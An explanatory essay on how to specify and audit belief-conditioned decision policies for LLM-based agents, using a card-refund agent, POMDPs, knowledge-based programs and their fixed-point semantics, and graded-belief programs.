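# How to specify and audit belief-conditioned decision policies of LLM-based agents

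## Beliefs, policies and LLM agents

A belief-conditioned policy maps what an agent believes to the action it takes next. Decision theorists and planning researchers have studied such policies for decades, for any agent that must act before it has all the facts, such as a robot that cannot tell which corridor it is in. They have recently become a practical concern for agents built on large language models (LLMs), programs in which a language model reads text, works out a next step and carries it out through software tools. A company that lets such an agent handle refunds will want it to act differently depending on whether it is sure of the facts, and will want a way to check that it does.

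### A payments agent

For example, an agent might answer complaints about card payments. When a customer reports a duplicate charge, the agent must refund the money, refuse, or check the ledger, the company's own record of payments. A wrong refund carries a loss of 100, a wrong refusal a loss of 20, and a check a loss of 2. The check shows whether the charge was duplicated, so the agent can then refund or refuse correctly. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios between the losses matter.

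| | The charge is a duplicate | The charge is not a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0 | −100 |
| Refuse | −20 | 0 |
| Check, then act on the result | −2 | −2 |

A sensible policy for this agent is to refund the charge if it knows the charge was duplicated, refuse if it knows the charge was not, and check otherwise. This covers every case, because the agent either knows one of the two things or knows neither. The agent never checks twice in a row, because after the first check it knows the answer. The conditions are about what the agent knows, not about the charge itself. "Refund if the charge was duplicated" would be a different instruction, which the agent could not follow without first finding out whether it was.

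### States, credences and utilities

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, describes a state as the external circumstances that determine which choice leads to which outcome. For the payments agent, the state is either that the company charged the customer twice or that it did not. The agent cannot see the state directly, but it receives observations, which are pieces of evidence that are more likely in some states than in others. A complaint is weak evidence because mistaken and dishonest customers complain too. We assume that a ledger entry is conclusive.

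In roughly the sense logicians use, the agent knows that a charge is a duplicate if it is a duplicate in every situation the agent's evidence leaves open. Knowledge in this sense is never false. All-or-nothing belief is weaker, because the agent can take the charge to be a duplicate and be wrong. Credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true).

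Philosophers dispute how credence relates to all-or-nothing belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes two proposals. Under the first, an agent should believe a proposition if it has a higher credence that the proposition is true than that it is false. The second, the Lockean thesis, requires a credence above some threshold. Under the first proposal, a credence of 0.51 is enough for belief, and a payments agent that issued a refund on that basis would lose 49 on average, compared with 2 for a check. This is one reason to write "know" rather than "believe" in the rule.

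Utilities are numbers that measure how good or bad an outcome is by the agent's lights, and the entries in the table above are utilities. Together with credences they give the expected utility of an act A, the average of its possible utilities weighted by the agent's credence in each state:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

Here Cr(S₁) is the credence in state S₁, and U(O₁) is the utility of the outcome that A brings about in that state. Suppose the payments agent has a credence of 0.9 in a duplicate. A refund then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10, compared with −18 for a refusal and −2 for a check. Checking is the best option even though the agent is nearly sure. At a credence of 0.99, the expected utility of a refund rises to −1, which is better than that of a check. The plain-language rule is therefore slightly too cautious for an agent that is allowed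 to act on a very high credence without knowledge.

### What a policy takes as its input

A policy gives an agent's action for every input, and policies differ in what they take as input. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with the naive approach, which maps the most recent observation directly to an action and remembers nothing. Under such a reflex policy, a robot navigating an office building does the same thing at every junction that looks the same. A payments agent with the same kind of policy would give the same answer to everyone who sent the same sentence, including a customer whose ledger entry it had read a minute earlier.

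A policy can instead take in the whole history of actions and observations. This throws nothing away, but the history keeps growing and much of it may have no bearing on the decision. Kaelbling and colleagues work with something more compact, the belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Their framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and it divides the agent into two parts. A state estimator computes a new belief state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. The policy then maps that belief state to an action. The estimator uses Bayes' rule, so that the new credence in a state s′, after action a and observation o, is proportional to

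O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

where b(s) is the old credence in s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action turns s into s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of the observation once the world is in s′. A belief state that the estimator has computed properly is a sufficient statistic for the history: no further fact about the past would tell the agent more about the present state or help it to earn more. The condition is a demanding one, since it presupposes correct figures for T and O.

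The agent's best guess about the state cannot replace the full distribution. A lost robot may need to read a sign, but its best guess about where it is does not indicate that it is lost. The framework also does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, so one policy can include "check" as well as "refund" and "refuse".

The tiger problem, a standard exercise in this field, closely resembles the payments case. A tiger sits behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. An agent with no prior information starts with a credence of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. One sound from the left raises this to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the credence falls back to 0.5. "Left,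 then right" and "right, then left" are different histories that produce the same belief, so a belief-conditioned policy must respond to both in the same way, while a history-conditioned policy can respond to them differently.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that LLM agents generally fail this condition, because the model responds to the text of the history, and two transcripts that support the same credence can differ in order, length or formatting. The argument is plausible, but their experiment does little to test it, because they did not run an agent that reads its own full history, which is the kind the argument is about. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, play the tiger problem 40 times in each setup. When the model saw only the latest observation, it opened a door at once in every game and chose correctly in 32. When a separate program computed the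 credences and gave the model only those, it listened 1.45 times per game on average and succeeded in 38. In a further run, this second setup succeeded in only 21 of 25 games, so luck may account for part of the difference.

### How an LLM agent runs

Most LLM agents are of that kind, because of how their main loop works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model then generates text, which may include reasoning and leads to either a final message for the user or a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a piece of software. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces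 a final message. In the payments case, the model might first reason and call the ledger. On the next pass, the prompt includes the ledger entry, and the model calls the refund tool. On the last pass, it writes to the customer.

Codex keeps each request stateless, so the prompt must contain everything the model is to take into account. The prompt grows with every pass, and it must fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can use in one call. When the conversation exceeds a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the original list of items with a shorter one. From then on, details missing from the shorter list can no longer affect what the agent does.

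Memory files extend the loop beyond one conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's model, Claude, create, read and edit files that persist between sessions. In the documentation's example, Claude looks through its memory directory, which contains a file of refund policies, before answering a customer-service ticket. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, instructions the user has written and notes Claude has made for itself carry knowledge from one session to the next.

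No part of this loop corresponds to the state estimator of a POMDP. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes the common design, which appends everything to the transcript and relies on the model to infer a belief implicitly from it each time it reasons about the next action. Some recent systems add an explicit belief component. In *PABU* (2026), one model maintains a compact belief in text and bases its later decisions on it. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) uses separate belief and policy models, and the policy model receives the current belief and the latest observation instead of the full history. In both systems a language model produces the belief, and nothing ensures that it matches the result of Bayes' rule.

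### Four things called the agent's belief

When someone says that the payments agent believes a charge is a duplicate, they may mean what the agent reports. For example, an auditor asks for a probability, and the model outputs "95%". This is an elicited belief, the easiest kind of evidence to collect.

They may instead mean what the model's activations encode. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and researchers train probes, usually small classifiers, to predict facts from them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, their probe predicted with 100% accuracy whether the model was carrying the key, on states absent from the probe's training data. Such a result shows that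 the information is available inside the model, but not that the model uses it to choose an action.

A third candidate is the memory file. If the agent noted last week that a customer was owed a refund, the file will still list the refund as owed after a colleague has paid it, until something rewrites the entry.

Finally, an agent's beliefs can be inferred from its behaviour. Some philosophers hold that having certain beliefs and desires just means that a system's actions can be predicted well enough by assuming it has them and is rational. If an agent refunds without checking, its behaviour fits a very high credence in a duplicate, but it also fits a modest credence and little concern about wrong refunds. Behaviour therefore reveals a belief only in combination with utilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) apply this approach by giving an LLM 16 different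 questions and decisions about the same case. They then use a statistical model to infer the single credence that best accounts for the answers, which they call a latent belief.

The four can differ because different processes produce them. A report is newly generated text, a probe's output is an outsider's inference, a memory file holds whatever the agent last saved, and the computation that selects an action does not have to use any of them. Okcu and colleagues give three illustrative examples in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way. Because the examples are only illustrations, they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

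It is also unclear what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder mention the base model, a single instance of it (the model together with the text in its context window) and a persona the model has adopted. They found that beliefs shift noticeably as an instance reasons, which suggests that the difference between the model and the instance sometimes matters. For the payments agent, the instance is the natural choice because the base model has no information about this customer.

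### Specifying and auditing

Specifying a policy means stating what it should be, whereas an auditor tries to find out which policy the agent follows. We can assess a specification without running the agent. For example, we can show on paper that the payments agent's rule covers every case and never costs more than 2. An auditor needs the agent itself, and must infer its mapping from beliefs to actions from a limited number of cases. Other mappings might fit those cases equally well.

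An agent could always open the ledger, ignore what it finds there, and refund anyone who attached a receipt. If nearly all customers with receipts are owed a refund and nearly all customers without them are not, its logs will look like those of an agent that follows the rule. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs a case in which the receipt and the ledger disagree.

The auditor must also decide what "know" refers to. Suppose the agent issues a refund and says it is certain the charge is a duplicate, but a probe of its activations gives a probability of 0.6 and its memory file records a single charge. The agent has followed the rule if the auditor goes by its report, but has broken it if the auditor goes by its activations or memory file. The auditor cannot settle the matter from the agent's behaviour in this one case, because the refund is itself the evidence that the agent took the charge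 to be a duplicate.

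## Knowledge-based programs

With minor edits, the payments agent's rule becomes a knowledge-based program. In such a program, the condition that must hold before the agent takes an action, called a guard, can test what the agent knows. Computer scientists developed these programs for networks of machines that exchange messages, because what one machine should do next often depends on what it knows about the others. Planning researchers also use them as plans, which can be much shorter than equivalent plans without tests for knowledge.

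Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning about Knowledge*, set out the standard form. Each line reads "if t ∧ k do a", where t is an ordinary test that the agent can settle from its own data, k is a test for knowledge and a is an action. A line may omit either test. The agent repeatedly picks a line whose guard holds and performs its action, and it does nothing if no guard holds. With K(φ) for "the agent knows that φ" and ¬ for "not", the payments agent's program is:

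```
case of
  if open ∧ K(duplicate) do refund
  if open ∧ K(¬duplicate) do refuse
  if open ∧ ¬K(duplicate) ∧ ¬K(¬duplicate) do check
end case
```

The ordinary test "open" is true until the agent has refunded or refused. Without it, the agent would refund the same charge repeatedly, because the program runs in a loop and the agent still knows after the first refund that the charge is a duplicate.

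A knowledge guard does not specify how the agent comes to know. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, a sender must get a single bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages. An ordinary program would have the sender repeat the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The knowledge-based program has it repeat the bit until it knows that the receiver knows the bit's value. If the channel turns out to deliver every message immediately, the knowledge-based program has the sender send the bit once and stop, while the ordinary program still has it wait for an acknowledgement. Similarly, if the payments agent's bank began sending infallible notices of duplicate charges, the program above would cover them without changes.

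### What it means to know

An agent's local state is everything it has access to at a given moment. For an LLM agent, the natural choice is the contents of the context window. A global state combines the local states of all the agents with whatever else matters, such as whether the company charged the customer twice. A run is one complete history, a point is a moment in a run, and a system is the set of all possible runs. An agent knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state.

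Suppose the payments agent faces only two possible runs. Both begin with the same complaint and continue with a check, but the company charged the customer twice in one run and once in the other. Before the check, the agent's local state is the same in both runs, so it does not know whether the charge is a duplicate. After the check, the transcripts differ, so the agent knows whether the charge is a duplicate.

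An outside observer ascribes this kind of knowledge to the agent, and Fagin and colleagues ascribe it even to wires. It therefore differs from the four things that people call an LLM agent's belief, which are what the model reports, what its activations encode, what it wrote in a memory file and how it behaves. None of these affects what the agent knows, except where it changes the agent's local state or the set of possible runs. If the prompt contains two ledger entries for the same purchase and the model misreads them, the agent still "knows" that the charge is a duplicate, and it violates the program if it refuses. It also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the proof.

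This gives auditors a definite meaning of "know" that they don't have to extract from the model. They do have to decide what the local state includes. If it includes a memory directory that the model has not opened, the agent counts as knowing things that have never been in its prompt.

### The circle and the fixed point

We cannot run a knowledge-based program directly. An agent can check an ordinary guard, such as "the ledger shows two charges", by looking at its own data. To check K(duplicate), it would have to consider every other point where its data would be the same, so it would need to know which runs are possible. But van der Meyden points out in his lecture slides, *Knowledge-Based Programs*, that this is circular, because the possible runs depend on what the agent does, which depends on which guards hold.

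The way out is to stop trying to compute the behaviour from the program and instead to test a proposed behaviour against it. Take any ordinary program, one without tests for knowledge, and work out all the runs it could produce. Over that set of runs, every knowledge guard is simply true or false at each local state. The ordinary program is an implementation of the knowledge-based program if it does what those guards require at every local state that it can reach. In symbols, a system S represents a knowledge-based program Pg if

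S = Runs(Pg^S, γ)

where Pg^S is the ordinary program that results from settling the guards of Pg by looking at S, and Runs(P, γ) is the set of runs that P produces in the setting γ. The setting, which the literature calls a context (it has nothing to do with context windows), consists of the possible initial states, the behaviour of the environment, the effects of actions and any restriction on which runs count. An equation of this kind, in which the same object appears as input and output, defines a fixed point.

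For the payments agent, the ordinary program "check, then refund if the ledger shows two charges and refuse if it shows one" produces the two runs described above. Over those runs, the guard for checking holds before the check, and the guard for refunding or refusing holds afterwards, so the program does what the guards require. The program "refuse every complaint" also produces two runs, but the agent has the same local state at the start of both, so it does not know whether the charge is a duplicate. The guards therefore require a check, but the program refuses, so it is not an implementation.

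### Programs with no implementation or with two

Nothing in the definition guarantees that the equation has a solution. Suppose that x starts at 0, the agent can see x, and nobody else can change it. The program is "if you know that x will never be 1, set x to 1". There are three things an ordinary program could do when x is 0:

- If it leaves x alone, x stays at 0 in the only possible run. The agent then knows that x will never be 1, so the guard holds and requires it to set x to 1.
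- If it sets x to 1, then x will be 1, the guard fails and the agent should have done nothing.
- If it may do either, x becomes 1 in some runs and not in others. The agent does not know that x will never be 1, so the guard fails again and the agent should never set x to 1.

No ordinary program passes the test, so the knowledge-based program has no implementation. Van der Meyden gives this example for a single bit.

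If the guard is changed so that the program reads "if you know that x will be 1, set x to 1", two different behaviours implement it. An agent that never sets x to 1 does not know that x will be 1, because it never will be, so the agent is right to do nothing. An agent that always sets x to 1 at once knows that x will be 1 because of what it is about to do, so it is right to act. An agent that might do either does not implement the program, since it would not know that x will be 1 and would have to leave x alone.

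These are easy mistakes to make in ordinary instructions. "Remind the finance team if you know that nobody will remind them" has the same structure as the program with no implementation. The writer probably means that the agent should send a reminder if nobody would otherwise. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* studies counterfactual guards of this kind.

Guards that don't refer to the future can also cause trouble. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) describes an agent that cannot see x, which again starts at 0. The agent may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and may set x to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. If x can become 1 but never 3, the agent knows that x is not 3, so it may set x to 1, as assumed. It is equally consistent for x to become 3 but never 1. The other two possibilities contradict themselves. If x could become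 neither 1 nor 3, both guards would hold and x could become both, and if x could become both, neither guard would hold.

A safety proof can also mislead when the program has no implementation. By the usual definition, a knowledge-based program satisfies a requirement if every system that represents it does. If no system represents it, it satisfies every requirement, including contradictory ones. A safety proof is therefore useful only with a proof that an implementation exists.

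### Choosing a meaning by iteration

*Knowledge-Based Asynchronous Programming* (de Haan, Hesselink and Renardel de Lavalette, 2004) defines exactly one meaning for every knowledge-based program, so that designers can reason about the program directly. The method starts by treating every conceivable sequence of states as possible, so the agents know as little as they can. It then works out what the program would allow the agents to do with that knowledge, takes the resulting sequences as the new set of possible ones, and repeats. If a step leaves the set unchanged, that set is the program's meaning, even if the sets grew and shrank along the way. Otherwise the sets eventually cycle, and the program's meaning is the last set before the first step that adds sequences back in.

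In one of their examples, two agents each have a private switch that is initially on, and each may turn its own switch off if it knows that the other's is on. Under the fixed-point definition, this program has two solutions, one in which only the first agent may act and one in which only the second may. The iteration reaches neither solution. It starts with neither agent knowing anything about the other's switch, so neither can act. But if neither can act, both know that the other's switch is on, so both can act. If both can act, neither knows that the other's switch is on, so neither can act, and the cycle repeats. The method gives the program the meaning in which both switches stay on forever. It gives the same kind of answer for another program, which has no fixed point.

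The method gives a program a unique meaning, but the behaviour it selects may not match the program. With both switches permanently on, each agent knows that the other's is on, so the program permits it to act, but under the selected behaviour it never can. Knapp and colleagues object that the method gives contradictory programs a meaning just as it does sensible ones. Their own method tracks what must be reachable and what cannot be, and refines both until they stop changing. In their example with x, this shows that x can be 0 and cannot be 2, but leaves 1 and 3 undecided. This result seems more useful to someone writing rules for an agent, because it identifies which behaviour the rules leave undetermined.

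### When there is exactly one implementation

Van der Meyden states a theorem that covers many practical programs. At most one system represents a knowledge-based program if the program's guards do not refer to other times and the setting meets two conditions. First, the setting never rules out a partial history that the agents and the environment have already produced. (It may require that every message eventually arrives, because any partial history can be continued in a way that meets this requirement.) Second, the setting provides witnesses, which means that whenever an agent does not know φ, there is a point at the same time or earlier where the agent has the same local state and φ is false.

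Agents that always know the time provide witnesses automatically, because two points with the same local state must then be equally far into their runs. There is then only one solution, because the setting fixes the initial states, which determine what the agents know at the start and so what they do first. Those actions determine the states they can be in one step later, what they know then, and so on. An agent's present knowledge never depends on what it will do later. Implementations can still differ in wording, or in what they prescribe for local states that never occur.

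The payments agent's program meets these conditions if the agent's transcript only grows. The guards concern an unchanging fact about the charge, and the agent can tell how many steps it has taken from the length of its transcript. Compaction can remove the agent's ability to count its steps, because it might turn two transcripts of different lengths into the same text. The harness could restore that ability by numbering the steps.

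These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Knapp and colleagues alter their example so that the agent may always set x to 1, may set it to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and may set it to 2 if it knows that x is not 3. Since x can be 1, the agent never knows that x is not 1, so x never becomes 3. The agent therefore knows that x is not 3 and may set it to 2. The program has exactly one solution, but it does not provide witnesses, because at the start the agent does not know that x is not 1 even though x has not been 1 in any run up to that time.

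When the conditions fail, someone has to search for implementations. If there are finitely many global states, a computer can in principle try every ordinary program that acts on the current local state. With three actions, a program could allow any of seven non-empty sets of actions at each local state, so ten local states give about 280 million candidates. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1997), in *Knowledge-based programs*, worked out exactly how hard it is in such finite settings to decide whether any system represents a given knowledge-based program, and whether only one does.

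Agents that remember everything they have observed have infinitely many possible local states, so this brute-force search cannot be used. For a single agent of this kind, *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) gives a procedure that constructs an ordinary program from requirements about knowledge and time, or shows that none exists. The paper applies this procedure to implementing knowledge-based programs. In the worst case, the procedure is no harder than constructing a program for an agent that can see everything. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) provides a language whose uses include reasoning about a knowledge-based program's possible implementations. Checking a statement in the most expressive version of the language can take exponential memory, but some restricted versions need only polynomial memory.

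*Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) extends MCK, a program-checking system, to build the implementation automatically. Previously, researchers had to guess an implementation and could use such systems only to verify it. The extended tool requires agents that know the time, guards that do not refer to other times, and programs that terminate. Huang and van der Meyden tested it on a logic puzzle and on the election of a leader among processes arranged in a ring, both far smaller problems than any involving the text of a customer conversation.

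### A robot with an imprecise sensor

Van der Meyden also uses a robot to show how one sensible rule can have several implementations. The robot moves along a line and must stop at position 2, 3 or 4. At each step the environment moves it forward one position or leaves it in place. A sensor gives its position with an error of at most 1, and the current reading is the robot's entire local state. We assume it starts at position 0.

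The safety requirement is that the robot never halts outside positions 2 to 4, and the liveness requirement is that it eventually halts. The knowledge-based program has one line: if K(position is 2, 3 or 4), do halt. Every implementation of this program is safe, because an agent can only know what is true. Whether the robot eventually halts depends on whether it ever knows that it is in one of those positions.

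A reading of 3 always suffices, since the position must then be 2, 3 or 4. A reading of 4 allows positions 3, 4 and 5, but whether the robot can actually be at 5 depends on its program. If it halts only at a reading of 3, it can miss that reading and carry on to position 5. For example, it might read 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4. When it reads 4, it therefore does not know that it is in the goal, and it is right to keep going. If it instead halts at readings of 3, 4 and 5, it can never get past position 4, because every possible reading there makes it halt. A reading of 4 then means position 3 or 4, a reading of 5 means position 4, and the robot is right to halt at both.

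| Ordinary program | Readings at which the robot knows it is in the goal | Implementation? | Safe? | Certain to halt if it keeps moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Halt at 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halt at 3 or 4 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Halt at 3, 4 or 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program that halts on a reading of 3 or 4 shows that little can be said about one rule in isolation. It differs from the program that halts on 3, 4 or 5 only in that it doesn't halt on 5, yet it is unsafe. A robot that reads 5 at position 4 moves on to position 5, where it may read 4 and halt.

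The guard here does not mention the future, but the theorem does not apply because the robot has no clock and no memory. Suppose that after three moves it is at position 3 and reads 4. It would know that it is in the goal if it could rule out position 5, which takes at least five moves to reach. A robot with a clock would rule it out. This robot cannot tell how many moves it has made, so what it knows after three moves depends on what its program would have it do later.

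Only one of the two implementations makes the robot halt, so the knowledge-based program does not satisfy the liveness requirement. An engineer could implement the program correctly and still produce a robot that drives past its goal.

### What happens when the setting changes

A knowledge-based program can behave very differently in different settings, even if it has exactly one implementation in each. In *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, Halpern considers an agent that repeatedly adds 1 to y if it knows that x is 0. The value of x never changes, and y starts at 0. If the agent can see x, it keeps adding to y in runs where x is 0. If it can see only y, and x might be any natural number, it never knows that x is 0, so y stays at 0. If it can see only y but x is 0 in every possible run, it always knows that x is 0, so y grows forever.

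Halpern was responding to an objection from the computer scientist Beverly Sanders. Narrowing the possible initial states of an ordinary program only removes runs, so anything that was true of all its runs is still true. With a knowledge-based program, it can become false. In the example, "y is never 1" holds when x might be any number, but fails once we restrict x to 0. Sanders thought this violated one of the most basic properties of programs.

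Halpern replied that it depends on what we mean by satisfying a requirement under an initial condition. One definition is that the program satisfies the requirement in every setting whose initial states meet the condition. Narrowing the condition then only removes settings, so the program still satisfies every requirement it satisfied before. Sanders considered only the largest such setting, in which every state that meets the condition is a possible initial state. The two definitions agree for ordinary programs and ordinary requirements, but not for knowledge-based programs.

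The reply answers the objection as stated, but somebody now has to prove the requirement for every smaller setting as well. Halpern also argues that the properties lost under Sanders' definition are either unimportant or ought to be lost. He imagines three processes in a line, where each passes on a value unless it knows that its neighbour already has it. If the third process is guaranteed to start with the same value as the first, the second no longer sends it a message. The property "the second process eventually sends the third a message" is lost, but this does not matter because the third process already has the value.

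His other main example is less reassuring. Several children, some with mud on their foreheads, can see one another but not themselves. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know that they are. If two children are muddy, each sees one muddy face and answers "no" the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered "yes", so both answer "yes" the second time. Suppose the father instead says that child 1 is muddy, which is more informative. Child 1 then answers "yes" immediately whatever the others look like, so the other muddy child never finds out. Halpern is right that this comes from the puzzle itself and not from the formalism. But we would have wanted to keep the property that every muddy child eventually knows they are muddy, and the more informative announcement removes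 it.

His claim about safety is better supported. If a guard requires the agent to know that an action is safe before taking it, the action is safe in every setting where the program has an implementation. The payments agent therefore never makes a wrong refund, even if the company's procedures change, as long as it actually follows its program under the new procedures.

Halpern also discusses requirements that are themselves about knowledge. "No unnecessary checks" is such a requirement. A check is unnecessary if the agent already knew the answer, and what the agent knew depends on all the other runs that could have happened. We therefore can't verify this requirement one run at a time, as we can with "no refund without a duplicate charge". An ordinary program can also start violating it without changing. If the bank begins to guarantee that its notices of duplicate charges are accurate,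 an agent that still opens the ledger after every notice is now making unnecessary checks.

### The same guard in two deployments

This complicates auditing because, as Fagin and colleagues note, an agent can be in the same local state in two systems and know something in one that it does not know in the other. For example, two companies might use the same payments agent, with payment processors that mark some charges as a "possible duplicate". At the first company, the processor flags a charge only when it has taken the money twice. At the second, it also flags some charges where the customer paid only once, after a failed attempt. If the agent receives an identical complaint with the same flag at both companies and issues a refund each time, it has followed its program at the first company but broken it at the second.

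The auditor therefore cannot tell whether a refund was permissible from the transcript alone, or from any number of transcripts of the same kind. The auditor also needs a description of the deployment, covering which situations could have produced this transcript and how the people and software around the agent behave. A clean audit at one company therefore does not show that the agent complies at another, even if the model, prompt and tools are identical.

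The result can also stop holding later. Suppose a second agent has always checked the ledger before marking a complaint "approved", so the payments agent can refund approved complaints without a check. If the company then lets the second agent approve small claims unchecked, the payments agent no longer knows that a small approved claim concerns a duplicate, even though its program hasn't changed and its inputs look the same as before. Changes to the agent's own rules can have the same effect. For example, the robot can safely halt at a reading of 4 only as long as it also halts at 5.

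Knowledge is also a strict standard. Even if only one flag in a thousand at the second company follows a failed payment, the agent must check before it refunds, because a single possible run in which the customer paid once makes the guard false. The standard also applies to the ledger. If there is any possible run in which its entries are wrong but look exactly like correct ones, the agent still does not know after reading them, and the program makes it keep checking indefinitely.

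## Programs that test degrees of belief

An agent that would keep checking forever if it had to know something can instead test whether its credence is high enough. The simpler case of a single-agent plan with reliable observations already shows what it takes to run and verify any program that tests an agent's beliefs.

### Knowledge-based programs as plans

In planning, a designer gives the agent an initial belief state and a description of what each action changes and reveals. The belief state here is just the set of situations the agent considers possible. The agent updates this set after every step and knows whatever is true in every situation still in it. It can therefore run a knowledge-based program directly, without searching for a fixed point, which is necessary when the program serves as a specification.

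*Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) gives the example of a machine with three components. The program takes the components in turn, and the agent tests any component whose state it doesn't know and repairs any it knows is broken. Suppose the agent starts out knowing that component 1 works only if both of the others do, and that at least one of the others is broken. It deduces that component 1 is broken and repairs it without a test. It then tests component 2. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, so the agent repairs component 3 without a test.

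An ordinary policy, which branches only on the latest observation, can produce the same behaviour (repair 1, test 2, and so on). But its author has to do the deductions in advance, and they are valid only for this starting information, whereas the knowledge-based program works unchanged for any starting information.

Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, list five requirements for a way of writing policies:

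- People should be able to understand the policy, for example to justify a decision after a failure.
- It should be concise.
- It should be generic, so that one policy serves a whole family of problems.
- It should be verifiable, meaning that reasonably efficient algorithms can check that it reaches its goal.
- It should be reactive, meaning that the agent can choose each action quickly.

No format can meet all five requirements. Zanuttini and colleagues recommend knowledge-based programs to meet the first four and give up the fifth. They concede that nobody can prove the claim about understanding, though the repair example supports it.

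A task built around satisfiability shows that conciseness and reactivity conflict. Satisfiability is the hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. In the task, the agent first reads a hidden formula piece by piece. It must then either set the variables so that the formula is true or declare that this is impossible, all before a deadline.

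A short knowledge-based program can make a formula true whenever a satisfying assignment exists. The agent cannot see how the variables are currently set, so after reading the formula, it considers the formula possibly true if and only if there is a satisfying assignment. If so, it goes through the variables one at a time, setting each to true if the formula could be true with that setting and the choices already made, and to false otherwise. This step takes one line per variable.

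A policy that was both short and quick to execute would solve satisfiability quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible (the exact assumption is that NP is not contained in P/poly). Under this assumption, any reactive policy for the task must be exponentially larger than the knowledge-based program. The program is short only because its guards contain the hard problem, which the agent has to solve at run time.

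### The cost of running and verifying them

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The table combines results from Zanuttini and colleagues with some from Lang and Zanuttini, who studied how hard it is to tell whether a suitable program exists.

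| Task | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Find the next action | Θ₂ᴾ-complete | Polynomial time, plus a logarithmic number of calls to a satisfiability solver |
| Verify a program without loops | Π₂ᴾ-complete | As hard as questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that …?" |
| Verify a program with loops | EXPSPACE-complete | Memory can grow exponentially |
| Decide whether a program of limited size would work | EXPSPACE-complete, or Σ₃ᴾ-complete without loops | Memory can grow exponentially, unless loops are ruled out |
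| Decide whether any program would work | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Time can grow doubly exponentially |

The first row is less discouraging than it looks because modern satisfiability solvers are fast. A designer can also unroll the program, or just its first few steps, into an ordinary policy before the agent starts. In settings where the agent can track its knowledge efficiently, it can also find its next action in polynomial time.

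Loops are a more serious problem. Zanuttini and colleagues construct a program that steps through almost every possible belief state before it stops. One version with only 21 yes-or-no variables runs for about 4.3 billion steps. Its actions provide no observations, so the tests for knowledge serve only as a counter. These results weaken the claim that knowledge-based programs are verifiable, at least for programs with loops. The payments agent's program contains a loop, but with one reliable check it finishes after two actions, so we can verify it by hand.

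### Tests for graded belief

In the programs discussed so far, an observation rules out every situation that conflicts with it. A noisy observation may rule out nothing, and an agent cannot gain knowledge from such observations, no matter how many it makes.

*From Knowledge-Based Programs to Graded Belief-Based Programs, Part I* (Laverny and Lang, 2005) replaces the test for knowledge with tests for belief of a given strength. Each situation has a rank, where 0 means normal, 1 exceptional, 2 doubly exceptional and so on, and infinity means impossible. At least one situation must have rank 0. The agent believes φ to degree i, written Bᵢφ, if every situation in which φ is false has rank i or higher. Knowledge is belief of infinite degree.

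An observation also assigns ranks. To take it into account, the agent adds the observation's ranks to its own, then subtracts the lowest total from all of them so that some situation again has rank 0. In their main example, a traveller asks passers-by whether the station is to the right or the left:

```
while ¬(B₂ right ∨ B₂ left) do ask
if B₂ right then go right else go left
```

A confident answer counts 2 and a hesitant one counts 1. The degree of belief is the difference between the totals for "right" and "left". Two hesitant answers of "right" therefore produce belief of degree 2, and the traveller goes right. A hesitant "right" followed by a hesitant "left" brings the degree of belief back to 0. If the answers keep cancelling out, the program never stops.

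Ranks are a coarse substitute for probabilities. Rank k stands for a probability of roughly εᵏ, where ε is a very small number that the designer never has to specify. Laverny and Lang chose ranks because they are much easier to combine with logic, and they suit cases where a few levels of confidence are enough. But the payments agent has to weigh a loss of 100 against a loss of 2, so it should act differently at a credence of 0.97 than at 0.997, and ranks don't distinguish the two.

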